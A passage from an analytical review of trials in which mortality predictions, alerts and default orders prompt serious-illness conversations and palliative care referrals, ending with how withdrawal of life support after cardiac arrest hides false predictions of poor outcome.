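| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54 to 1.98) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70 to 4.24) |
| Entry into hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78 to 2.59) |

The use of cancer drugs was the only outcome that changed by more than chance would easily explain. Manz and colleagues conclude that the system reduced this use, but the evidence is thin. Before the switch, 24 of 231 patients received these drugs in their last two weeks of life. At the later rate, about 17 would have received them, seven fewer.

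The adjusted odds ratio also looks unstable. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 0.70, a much weaker effect than the adjusted 0.25. Among patients the model had flagged, the share receiving the drugs fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted ratio of 0.37 could be due to chance. Among patients it had not flagged, the adjusted ratio was 0.84. An overall estimate normally lies between those of its two subgroups, but this one is lower than both, so it must depend heavily on how the researchers adjusted the data. A fourfold reduction in the odds is hard to believe, though a modest reduction is plausible, since doctors who discuss a patient's goals may well stop a futile treatment sooner.

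### What a flag meant

By the end of follow-up, 795 of the 2,261 flagged patients had died (35.2%), compared with 622 of the 18,245 others (3.4%). The death rate was therefore roughly ten times as high among flagged patients. But 1,466 flagged patients were still alive, and 44% of all deaths were among patients the model had not flagged.

These figures are good enough for prompting conversations. The 10% threshold implies that an unneeded conversation does one-ninth as much harm as a needed one does good. The model flagged 795 patients who died and 1,466 who survived, so if every flag had led to a conversation, which usually didn't happen, the flags would have done as much good as about 632 needed conversations and no unneeded ones (795 − 1,466/9). If doctors had instead stopped treating every flagged patient, and stopping harmed each survivor as much as it helped each patient who died, the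 result would have been a net harm (795 − 1,466 = −671). The harm could be far greater, because a patient who would have lived might die.

A stricter threshold would not solve this. Physician's Weekly reports that in an earlier test of the Penn model, a 40% threshold flagged only 2.5% of patients. Of those, 45.2% died within 180 days, so more than half lived longer.

### The prediction and the nudges

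The Penn trial tested a prediction, a list, a comparison with colleagues and a text message as a package, so Manz and colleagues cannot separate their effects. They suspect that the automatic texts mattered most.

Conversations also became more common with patients whom the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. Because there were so many of these patients, they accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations that clinicians recorded after the switch. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.07, not much below the 2.62 for flagged patients, and the intervals overlap widely.

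The researchers suggest that clinicians got into the habit of thinking about prognosis. A simpler explanation is that the weekly email counted conversations with all patients, so a clinician who was behind colleagues could catch up by talking with anyone. Either way, much of the increase may have come from general pressure to hold these conversations. The prediction still helped direct the conversations, since the rate rose by about 10 percentage points among flagged patients and 2 among the rest.

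A second Penn trial, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), tested some of the parts. It enrolled 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of death of 10% or more. All the clinicians received text reminders, which were routine at Penn by then. The researchers randomly chose which clinical teams would receive weekly comparisons with colleagues and, separately, which patients would receive a short questionnaire before their visit. This factorial design tested the two measures both alone and together.

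| Added to the text reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 11.5% |
| Questionnaire for the patient | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Neither addition had a detectable effect alone. The two together may have helped, perhaps because both doctor and patient must be willing to talk, but the result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049). The combination also did not lead to more referrals to palliative care or less aggressive treatment before death. Even in the group with the most conversations, about 86% of patients had none recorded. The comparisons with colleagues probably don't explain the first trial's result, although they might matter more where nobody is sending texts.

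Only 17.4% of flagged patients died in this trial, about half the share in the first trial, although the threshold was the same. The first trial limited each clinician's list to six patients and followed some patients for longer, which probably explains much of the difference. A doctor who expected a third of flagged patients to die, as in the first trial, would have greatly overestimated the risk for these patients.

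Neither trial tested whether the reminders need a machine-learning model. A study by Manz and others at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston partly answers this. They chose 1,051 patients because they were starting a treatment that doctors normally use when the prognosis is poor. The share with a recorded conversation within 60 days was 10.7% with no reminders, 16.7% when clinicians got an email, 10.6% when patients got a letter and questionnaire, and 17.3% with both, according to the ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care*. Only the combination differed significantly from no reminders. So reminders can work when the trigger is a fact about treatment that any oncologist would recognise. None of these trials compared such a rule directly with a learned model, so they don't show what the model adds.

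### Recorded conversations and patients' experience

The trials counted records of conversations, which are an imperfect guide to what people said. When the Dana-Farber researchers also searched the free text of clinicians' notes by computer, the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 10.7% to 22.6% in the group without reminders, and from 17.3% to 32.5% in the group with both reminders. The official section of the record had therefore included conversations for only about half of these patients. The Penn researchers relied on a particular type of note in that section, so some of their increase could reflect better record-keeping. The Dana-Farber result suggests that record-keeping was not the only reason, since the gap between the groups remained when the free text was counted.

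The Penn researchers did not measure how patients felt about the conversations, whether their quality of life improved or whether they got the care they wanted. Manz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such conversations eased distress, but clinicians may handle them less well when prompted by a text message than when they choose the moment themselves.

Of the 1,166 patients who answered the factorial trial's questionnaire, 88.3% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, which supports raising the subject. But 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. A good conversation with one of these patients might lead to more treatment, so a fall in chemotherapy does not by itself show that the talks went well.

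### Alerts to hospital doctors at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina tried alerts later in the course of illness, after patients had been admitted. *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients* (Patel, Mara and colleagues, 2024) describes the first project, on a cancer ward. A model estimated each patient's risk of death within 24 hours of admission. A quality improvement specialist checked the flagged cases, then emailed the senior doctor, the nurse manager and other staff. The email encouraged the doctor to hold and record an advance care planning conversation, or to reply if one would be inappropriate.

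Before the alerts, 2.3% of 88 flagged patients had a recorded conversation, compared with 80.5% of 77 with the alerts. The groups were small, and the 11-month gap between them included the start of the pandemic. Other changes on the ward could have contributed to the rise, and some earlier conversations may have gone unrecorded.

The alerts did not significantly change the use of hospice, intensive care or do-not-resuscitate orders, or how many patients died in hospital. The study had so few patients that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They also suggest that the conversations came too late to change much. Nearly half of the patients in the alert group died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

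Staff also responded to the alerts less often over time. For the first three and a half months, they recorded a conversation after every alert. By August 2021, less than a year after the launch, they did so after only 44.4%. No major staffing change explains the decline, and Patel and colleagues suspect that people grew tired of the messages.

The Duke team's results show that a hospital misses many more deaths if it flags only patients who are almost certain to die. At the "medium" threshold for death within 30 days, the model flagged 50.1% of the patients who died, and 28.8% of flagged patients died. At the "critical" threshold, 84.1% of flagged patients died, but the model flagged only 1.7% of the patients who died. These figures come from hospital patients in general, so they may differ for people with cancer.

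A randomised trial gave a more modest estimate of what such alerts do. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) studied 70 senior doctors caring for 314 high-risk patients on Duke's general medicine service. They assigned the doctors to receive either an email and a page about these patients or no alert. Doctors who got alerts recorded a conversation with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% in the other group.

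The result is less clear when notes by any clinician count. Clinicians recorded a conversation with 52.8% of patients in the alert group and 42.8% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. The alerts may partly have changed which clinician had the conversation and wrote the note. Whether the conversation happens matters more to the patient than who has it. But the trial was small, and its results are also consistent with a worthwhile increase (the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.81 to 2.13).

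Other hospital studies have also linked alerts to more recorded discussions. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a non-randomised study at Washington University in St Louis, found that patients whose doctors received alerts were five times as likely as matched patients to have a recorded discussion of their goals. According to Patel and colleagues, more of these patients had orders limiting resuscitation, but other aspects of their care near death did not change.

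Walter, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Quality Improvement Study Using a Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction Model* that an earlier project on Duke's general wards roughly doubled the odds of a recorded conversation. Patients with a recorded conversation stayed in hospital for 9.7 days on average, compared with 7.6 for those without one. The conversations did not necessarily prolong these stays, because sicker patients stay longer, which gives staff more time to talk with them.

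### Patients whom a score misses

A patient can need a serious illness conversation without being likely to die soon. *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* describes a survey in which 20 primary care doctors in Boston judged 284 of their patients without seeing a model's predictions of death within a year. The doctors thought such a conversation was appropriate for 179 of the patients, including 56 whom the model had not flagged.

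The problem would be larger in an ordinary clinic, where low-risk patients usually far outnumber the rest. The researchers had chosen about equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, and the doctors wanted a conversation with 40% of those at low risk. However, only 20 of the 66 doctors invited took part, and they may have been unusually keen on such conversations. *Enhancing serious illness communication using artificial intelligence* mentions proposals to train models on other signs of need, such as loss of physical function, distress or the strain on a patient's carers.

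A model can also begin to miss patients it would once have identified. During the pandemic, the Penn model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found the decline, said the system had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one.

*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) identifies a fall in blood tests as the likely cause. When Parikh and colleagues built the 2019 version, they replaced missing blood results with the median for all patients. If the version in the clinics did the same, a very sick patient who had skipped their tests would have looked average. The model's overall discrimination and calibration barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those two measures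 would not have noticed the fault.

Some patients have too little data to receive a score. Piscitello, Schell and Schenker, with colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, studied a hospital that used predictions of death within 90 days to decide where to encourage conversations about goals. They compared 3,643 patients whose predicted risk was above 30% with 10,067 who had no score. The patients without scores were younger, more often non-White (29% against 13%) and more often on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes (22% against 9%). When they matched patients by severity of illness, those with a high score had about twice the odds of a recorded conversation as those without a score.

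The scores may not have caused the whole gap. Patients with long hospital records tend to have doctors who know them, which makes such conversations easier with or without an alert. Still, a programme that directs staff towards patients with high scores probably takes some attention away from patients without a score.

Among patients who do receive scores, alerts might narrow existing gaps. In the first Penn trial, the share of appointments with a recorded conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2% for Medicaid patients, a larger relative increase than for other patients. Manz and colleagues suggest that the system may have counteracted clinicians' biases. This is plausible because an automatic list does not depend on which patients a doctor feels comfortable approaching. But the researchers tested for differences by age, race, sex, insurance and type of clinic, and only the difference by insurance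 was significant (P = 0.03), so it could be due to chance.

A hospital could ask a clinician to review every patient without a score. At the Pittsburgh hospital, that would have meant about 18 patients a day, so staff would probably need another criterion, such as admission to intensive care, to decide whom to see first.

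## Referral to palliative care by default

The emails and text messages at Penn and Duke changed a patient's care only if a doctor acted on them. With a default order, the hospital's software refers every patient who meets set criteria to palliative care and notifies the doctor, and the referral goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it in time.

In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at Tennessee Oncology, a network of community clinics that treats an estimated 37% of Tennessee residents with cancer. The clinics already had palliative care specialists, on site or by video, and guidelines recommend that patients with advanced cancer see one early. But an oncologist had to think of making the referral, explain it to the patient and place the order, and few patients were referred.

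### One patient's route to a visit

Suppose a 68-year-old man with stage IV lung cancer is due to see his oncologist on Wednesday. On the Sunday before, software checks the records of everyone with an appointment that week and adds up points for signs that a patient needs palliative care. Patients qualify with one point if their cancer is stage IV and with two if it is stage III.

The score adds up points by a fixed rule and is not a learned model. The researchers adapted it from the 2022 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. It is meant to reflect how much a patient needs a specialist, and it gives no probability of death. Nobody had validated it on patients elsewhere.

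Next, a member of the research staff opens the man's chart and checks that the score is right, that he is alive and not in hospice, and that he has no palliative care visit booked. The oncologist then gets a message in the record system's inbox with the reason he qualifies. To stop the referral, the oncologist must reply within 48 hours and is asked to give a reason.

If no such reply comes, a nurse who coordinates palliative care phones the patient and, following a script, offers him a visit, which he can decline. If he accepts, the nurse books it, using the score to decide how urgent it is.

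### Results in Tennessee

The researchers randomly assigned seven clinics, with 296 patients, to the default system and eight clinics, with 266 patients, to usual care. All 562 patients had stage III or IV lung cancer or a cancer of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the default clinics had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% in the usual-care clinics. For two years, doctors in both groups had received reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues', so those comparisons had not been enough.

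Doctors let 265 of the 296 referrals stand (89.5%). Of those 265 patients, 166 accepted the nurse's offer (62.6%), and 130 patients in the default clinics went on to complete a visit. Patients stopped about three times as many referrals as doctors did (99 compared with 31). Only four of those 99 patients gave a reason. Two had their symptoms under control, and two felt they had too many appointments.

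Within 24 weeks, 179 patients died. In the default clinics, 6 of the 92 who died (6.5%) had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) in the other clinics. The result therefore depends on only 20 people. The reported P value of 0.05 is also a little odd, because the published interval for the odds ratio, 0.1 to 0.7, would normally go with a much lower one. A real reduction is still plausible, because the decision to give chemotherapy is largely the oncologist's, and the first Penn trial's result was in the same direction.

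Entering hospice less than three days before death, a sign that hospice came too late to help much, was about as common in both groups (9.8% and 13.8%, a difference that chance could explain). Death rates were also similar, at 31.1% and 32.7%, with no sign that the referrals shortened lives.

Quality of life did not differ either, nor did patients' sense of being heard and understood. This is disappointing because earlier trials of palliative care in cancer had improved quality of life, but the measurement was weak. About half of the patients who answered the first survey did not answer at 24 weeks. The researchers also compared patients who had received palliative care with a random sample from the usual-care clinics, which loses much of randomisation's protection against bias. Patients who saw a specialist typically did so about three times, compared with up to six in earlier trials.

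### A default order in 11 hospitals

The largest completed trial of default referral, reported in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024), chose patients by age and diagnosis rather than by a prediction. They were 65 or older and had advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung disease), dementia or kidney failure. The trial ran in 11 American hospitals and had a stepped-wedge design, like Penn's first trial. The main analysis covered 24,065 hospital stays of at least three days.

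On the GeriPal podcast, Katherine Courtright and the senior author, Scott Halpern, explained how the default order worked. At 2 pm on the patient's second day in hospital, the software created an order for a palliative care consultation. When the treating doctor next opened the chart, an alert showed the reason for the order and where to cancel it. The order stayed inactive for 24 hours and then, unless cancelled, went to the palliative care team.

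The share of patients who saw the palliative care team rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and they saw it about a day sooner. Doctors cancelled only 9.6% of the default orders. For 53.1% of those, they said the patient had no palliative care needs at the time, according to Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024).

Roughly 45% of patients never saw a specialist even though their doctors let the order stand. Some went home or died first. Often the palliative care team was too busy, since the trial allowed hospitals to hire more staff but did not require them to. The teams chose whom to see using their existing methods, which the researchers did not systematically record.

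Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change. Among the 27.3% of patients who saw a specialist only because of the default, the researchers estimated that the median stay was 9.6% shorter. This estimate assumes that the order affected a patient's stay only through the consultation, which is reasonable but hard to check. Halpern acknowledged that the trial measured length of stay because hospitals had paid for palliative care teams in the belief that they shortened it. He and Courtright have sworn never to use it as a main outcome again.

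### Predictions, suggestions and defaults

Palliative Connect, a small earlier project at a Penn hospital, did attach a default to a mortality prediction. *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019) describes how the system triggered a consultation on the second day in hospital for anyone whose predicted risk of death within six months was 30% or more. In the eight weeks before it began, the palliative care team saw 22 of 138 such patients (16%). In eight weeks with the system, the team saw 85 of 134 (63%), almost four times the earlier share. The published abstract gives the increase as 74%, but that figure divides the rise in the number of patients seen by the later count instead of the earlier one.

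More patients also had advance care planning on record (28% against 17%), and more went home with palliative care arranged. Hospice referrals and changes to resuscitation orders did not clearly differ. Like Duke's project on the cancer ward, this was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison.

*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-learning model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that scored inpatients from 0 to 100 for their need for palliative care. The researchers chose to predict need rather than risk of death partly because many patients at high risk of dying do not need a specialist. Each weekday an operator picked the 12 patients with the highest scores, which was about as many as the palliative care team could handle. A member of that team reviewed the list and, if they agreed that a patient needed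 a visit, suggested that the treating doctors make a referral. The patient was not referred unless those doctors acted on the suggestion.

In a stepped-wedge trial across 12 nursing units, an AI decision support tool raised palliative care consultations to 1.44 times the usual rate (95% interval 1.11 to 1.92), according to *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023). Fewer patients were readmitted to hospital within 60 or 90 days. That result needs confirming, because the protocol specified readmissions within 30 days and the analysis excluded a third of the randomised patients.

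An alert or referral tool does not always increase the use of palliative care. At the University of Missouri's hospitals, a machine-learning model triggered an alert when a patient's score passed 50%. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) reports no improvement in palliative care consultations. The model ranked patients much less accurately in use than in development, and the hospitals withdrew it after 16 months. In another project, oncologists filled in a digital referral tool at every visit. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* reports that 21% of patients were referred, compared with 20% before.

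| Setting | How the system chose patients | If the doctor did nothing | Patients who had a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee clinics | Points rule from guidelines | Referral went ahead | 43.9%, against 8.3% |
| 11 hospitals | Age and diagnosis | Referral went ahead | 43.9%, against 16.6% |
| Palliative Connect | Learned model of death within six months | Referral went ahead | 63%, against 16% |
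| Mayo Clinic | Learned model of need | No referral | 1.44 times the usual rate |
| Missouri | Learned model of death | No referral | No improvement |

These projects differed in many other ways, and none directly compared a default with an alert for the same patients. But the size of the effect seems to follow the third column far more closely than the second. The two systems without a learned model did very well, and the worst result came from a learned model without a default. Courtright said in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics*, "Predictive models on their own do not improve care."

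A 2026 meta-analysis pooled five randomised trials, with 26,701 patients, and found that automated referral made patients 2.67 times as likely to have a consultation as usual care did. This figure is less general than it looks, because the 11-hospital trial appears to account for about 90% of the patients. The separate ratio for cancer, 5.31, is identical to the Tennessee trial's own result. The pooled systems also ranged from default orders to lists that staff screened by hand, so a hospital planning one of them should not expect the average result.

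Across two trials, the meta-analysis also found slightly more deaths in hospital with automated referral (risk ratio 1.13, P = 0.05). It attributes this to staff recognising dying patients earlier and turning to comfort care. That could be right, but a pooled ratio cannot show why more patients died in hospital.

### A trial of defaults at high predicted risk

A much larger trial now under way does use a mortality prediction. COMPASS-PC, which Halpern and Courtright lead, involves 48 hospitals in two American health systems, Trinity Health and Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces gives a target of 78,302 patients, each with a predicted risk of death within a year of at least 70%. The researchers are randomly assigning hospitals to three groups:

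- In the first, patients with a risk of 70% to 94% receive usual care.
- In the second, hospital staff train in basic palliative care, and an alert asks them to record which parts of it they have provided or to explain why they have not.
- In the third, the software orders a specialist consultation by default, and the doctor has 24 hours to cancel it.

Patients with a risk of 95% or more get the default order in all three groups, so the trial cannot show how a default affects the sickest patients.

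The first patient enrolled in February 2026, and the researchers expect to finish measuring the main outcome in November 2029, so there are no results yet. The main outcome is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital over six months. This is a better measure than length of stay because patients who die early lose those days, so it would reflect any tendency of the referrals to shorten life. According to the PAIR Center's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary And Specialist Services for Palliative Care (COMPASS-PC)*, the investigators expect trained hospital staff to do about as well as specialists, and both to do better than usual care.

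Penn Medicine first announced the trial with a threshold of 50% rather than 70%, and a pilot in six hospitals used 60%, according to Veeva's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary and Specialist Services for Palliative Care*. In a net benefit calculation, acting only at 70% implies that a false flag does more than twice as much harm as a true flag does good (0.7/0.3), which is implausible for a palliative care visit.

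The more likely reason is a shortage of specialists. The Mayo team set its limit of 12 patients a day for that reason, and Halpern said the 11-hospital trial raised its minimum age from 45 to 65 after the palliative care teams saw how many patients to expect. A high threshold is a sensible way to ration a scarce service, but patients at 40% risk may still benefit from palliative care.

### Who decides when nobody cancels

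Default referral arguably protects choice because the doctor and the patient can each refuse it. Halpern argues that in the 11-hospital trial, cancelling an order took no more effort than placing one normally would. The old arrangement was also a default. Patients got no referral unless their doctor thought of it, so similar patients could be treated differently because they had different doctors. Few patients who aren't referred know that they could ask. The new system in Tennessee let more patients make the decision than before. It offered palliative care to as many as 265 people, and 99 of them did not take up the offer.

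The obvious objection is that doctors hardly ever cancel the orders. Courtright takes the low cancellation rate as a sign that clinicians generally found the orders acceptable, according to Raeke (2024) in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*. But the rate doesn't distinguish doctors who read the message and agreed from those who never opened it. The Tennessee system also required a written reason for refusing, which made refusing more work than not responding.

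Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the 31 patients whom doctors held back from referral and the rest. If doctors had been weighing each case, one might expect the patients they held back to be less ill, for instance. But with so few of these patients, the study could easily have missed differences, and the doctors may have known things that were not in the record. The most common reason doctors gave, for 12 patients, was that symptoms or loss of function were not severe enough. For another seven, the doctor thought it was too early, although guidelines recommend early referral.

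According to Penn Medicine, doctors turned down about 43% of the consultations that Palliative Connect triggered, often because they felt they were already meeting the patient's needs or saw none. Once a doctor had accepted, no patient or carer declined. The cancellation rate can be 10% in one place and 43% in another, and it probably depends a good deal on how the hospital puts the question, so a low rate is poor evidence of agreement.

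A default seems to take much of the decision away from the treating doctor. Part of it passes to whoever wrote the criteria, and part to the patient. In the 11 hospitals, a large part passed to the palliative care teams, who left far more referred patients unseen than doctors had excluded by cancelling referrals.

A hospital could instead require doctors to choose whether to start palliative care. A Penn trial with a planned 16,000 participants uses an alert that asks the clinician to provide palliative care personally, call a specialist or defer the decision, according to BiotechHunter's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*. The alert makes the doctor decide, but it also adds an interruption. Another trial will move nine hospitals from usual care to an alert and then to a default order, both triggered by signs of need rather than predicted death. It should provide the direct comparison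 of these approaches that is missing so far, with first results due in 2027 or 2028, according to the PAIR Center's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care (NEEDS-PC)*.

Referral by default takes a decision away from an inattentive doctor, but the decision is not a grave one. A mistaken referral means a phone call or an unneeded visit for the patient, and perhaps a fright at the words "palliative care". The nurse, the patient and the specialist can each correct it, and the patient's other treatment continues in the meantime. It could also harm another patient by taking up the specialist's time. There was no clear sign of this in Palliative Connect, since doctors requested consultations for about the same share of lower-risk patients as before (4% against 5%).

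A palliative care visit is low-stakes in itself, but it can lead to weightier decisions. In the 11-hospital trial, patients in the default group had 1.4 times the odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 1.3 times the odds of leaving for hospice. About the same share of each group died in hospital, though that count misses anyone who died soon after leaving. Nearly a third of the patients had dementia, so in many cases a surrogate must have made the choice.

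These orders may well have been what the patients wanted. The trial could not establish whether they were, and Halpern says there is still no good way to measure whether care matches a patient's goals. At least someone had to discuss and write each order. If a hospital made the do-not-resuscitate order itself the default, an unread message could be the reason staff didn't try to restart a patient's heart, and there might be no later conversation to catch the mistake.

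## Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

A patient can turn down a mistaken referral to palliative care. But after doctors switch off a ventilator and the patient dies, nobody can correct a mistaken forecast, and usually nobody can tell that it was mistaken. This problem is especially serious for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors usually forecast these patients' outcomes by combining several tests, not by using a learned model, but a computed prediction used in the same way would create the same problem.

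Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe an invented patient called Hans, aged 62. His heart stops, and his brain goes without oxygen until a team resuscitates him. He does not wake up. Over the next few days, doctors in intensive care test how badly his brain is damaged. The usual tests include:

- checking whether his pupils react to light and whether he blinks when something touches his eye
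- recording his brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG)
- stimulating a nerve at the wrist to see whether the signal reaches the surface of the brain
- measuring neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood
- scanning his brain

The results are bad, and the doctors expect that if Hans ever woke, he would have a very poor quality of life. After discussing this with his family, they agree to stop life support, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but nobody will find out whether Hans would have recovered.

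Most patients who survive the first few days after resuscitation but die in intensive care do so after doctors withdraw life support, according to Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025) in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*. Death almost always follows withdrawal. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients from whom doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, of whom 68 died in hospital and one was transferred.

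### How a death hides a false alarm

In this field, a test is "positive" if it points to a poor recovery. A false positive is a positive result in a patient who would have recovered with continued treatment. The false-positive rate is the share of recovering patients who had a positive result.

To measure that rate, researchers compare each test result with what happened to the patient. They count the test as correct if Hans tested positive and died after doctors stopped life support, even if he would have woken a week later with continued treatment, because his record would be the same either way.

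A test with no predictive value can therefore appear perfectly accurate. Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma and 200 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors flip a coin for each patient and withdraw treatment if it lands heads.

| | Would have recovered | Would not have recovered | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, treatment withdrawn | 100 | 400 | 500 deaths |
| Tails, treatment continued | 100 | 400 | 100 recoveries, 400 poor outcomes |

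Suppose doctors predict death by tossing a coin for each patient and withdraw life support if it lands heads. Every patient with heads dies, so the coin's positive predictive value appears to be 100%. None of the 100 patients who recover had heads, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero. The true rate is 50%, because another 100 patients, who had heads and died, would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors had withdrawn treatment from only a random half of the patients with heads, 50 of those 100 would have survived, showing that the predictions were wrong. The measured false-positive rate would then be 50 out of 150, or 33%, which is still too low.

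Mertens and colleagues call a prediction "transformative" if it changed the outcome and "operative" if it only changed how a poor outcome came about. In an operative case, withdrawing life support still causes the death, but the patient would never have woken, so the forecast was right. Nobody can tell which kind of case Hans was, so his death is not evidence for or against the test.

Overly optimistic forecasts are easy to recognise, because the family and staff live with the result when a patient expected to recover well is left with severe brain damage. Mertens and colleagues fear that this will make doctors more pessimistic over time. They offer no measurements of such a change, and they note that seeing a patient recover after a poor forecast tends to counteract it by making doctors more cautious, at least for a while. However, doctors can see such a recovery only if treatment continued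 after the forecast.

### An expert review of patients who died

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge what might have happened if treatment had continued. The study used the records of 2,391 adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at a single centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. It excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn solely because of an advance directive, since those decisions were not based on a forecast.

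| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Regained consciousness and left hospital alive | 620 (25.9%) |
| Left hospital unresponsive, or met the criteria for brain death | 340 (14.2%) |
| Died after withdrawal because of a poor neurological forecast | 867 (36.3%) |
| Died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest | 564 (23.6%) |

The researchers classified the outcomes of the last two groups, 1,431 patients in all, as uncertain. They included the 564 patients who died of organ failure or a second arrest because doctors may have withheld treatments such as dialysis from patients they thought would never wake. That reason is fair, but the paper's abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after limitation or withdrawal of treatment, which is more than the records show.

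The records alone can't establish how many of the 1,431 could have recovered. The share of all the patients who had the potential for a good outcome could therefore be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have.

To narrow this range, 38 international experts reviewed the cases by video in groups of three or four. They saw each patient's history, brain scans and EEG, and could ask for more details from the record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. The experts spent 1,032 hours on this work and produced 4,381 estimates, about three per patient.

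| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The figure of 63.8% includes every patient for whom at least one expert saw a chance of recovery, so it rises as more experts review each case. It does not mean that most of these patients would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%, and if 913 patients each had a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered.

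For 686 patients (47.9%), some experts put the chance of recovery below 1% and others put it at or above 1%. Elmer and colleagues chose this threshold because an earlier international survey of medical professionals had identified it as clinically relevant. If a hospital withdrew treatment only when the chance of recovery was under 1%, the decision for nearly half of the patients studied could have depended on which specialist was on duty.

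The estimates may have been too low, because the experts knew that each patient had died and had trained in a field where withdrawing life support hides wrong predictions of death. Experts who worked at the Pittsburgh centre also gave lower estimates than outsiders. But the rating scale may have raised the estimates, since five of its seven options were above 1% and, as Elmer and colleagues acknowledge, some experts may have felt obliged to use the whole scale.

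The researchers checked the experts' judgement in two ways. They showed the same experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the answers were usually the same. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. However, the experts saw information on these patients up to the day they left hospital, so signs of recovery may already have been obvious. The second check therefore does not show how well the experts could judge a patient who died on the second or third day.

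Early withdrawal is also a concern. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. Doctors were therefore stopping treatment at a point when some patients who later recovered were still unconscious.

### Patients whose treatment continued

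Experts can only estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. Researchers can also match patients whose treatment doctors withdrew early with similar patients whose treatment continued, and see how many of the second group recover. Nolan and colleagues cite two such studies, which suggest that withdrawal within 72 hours is common and may have caused the deaths of a substantial share of patients who could have recovered well. But researchers can match patients only on what the records contain. If doctors stopped early because of something they saw but did not record, the matched patients were not alike, and the comparison exaggerates the number of avoidable deaths.

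Across nine American hospitals, the rate of withdrawing life support for neurological reasons within 72 hours ranged from 20% to 60%, and it was lower where doctors consulted neurologists more often. The hospitals may have had different kinds of patients, but a threefold difference suggests that local habits matter too.

The best evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, because patients wrongly predicted to have a poor outcome then have a chance to recover. In a South Korean registry, doctors withdrew life support from only 12 patients (0.9%). Researchers used the registry to test the 2021 European rules, which predict a poor outcome only when a patient has at least two separate warning signs. They found no false positives, with a 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate of 0% to 3.4%.

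The German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after their arrest and whose treatment continued for at least the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, meaning they could walk unaided even if they needed some help. For each test, the table shows how many of the tested patients who recovered had received a false alarm.

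| Warning sign | False alarms by day 7 | False alarms by day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
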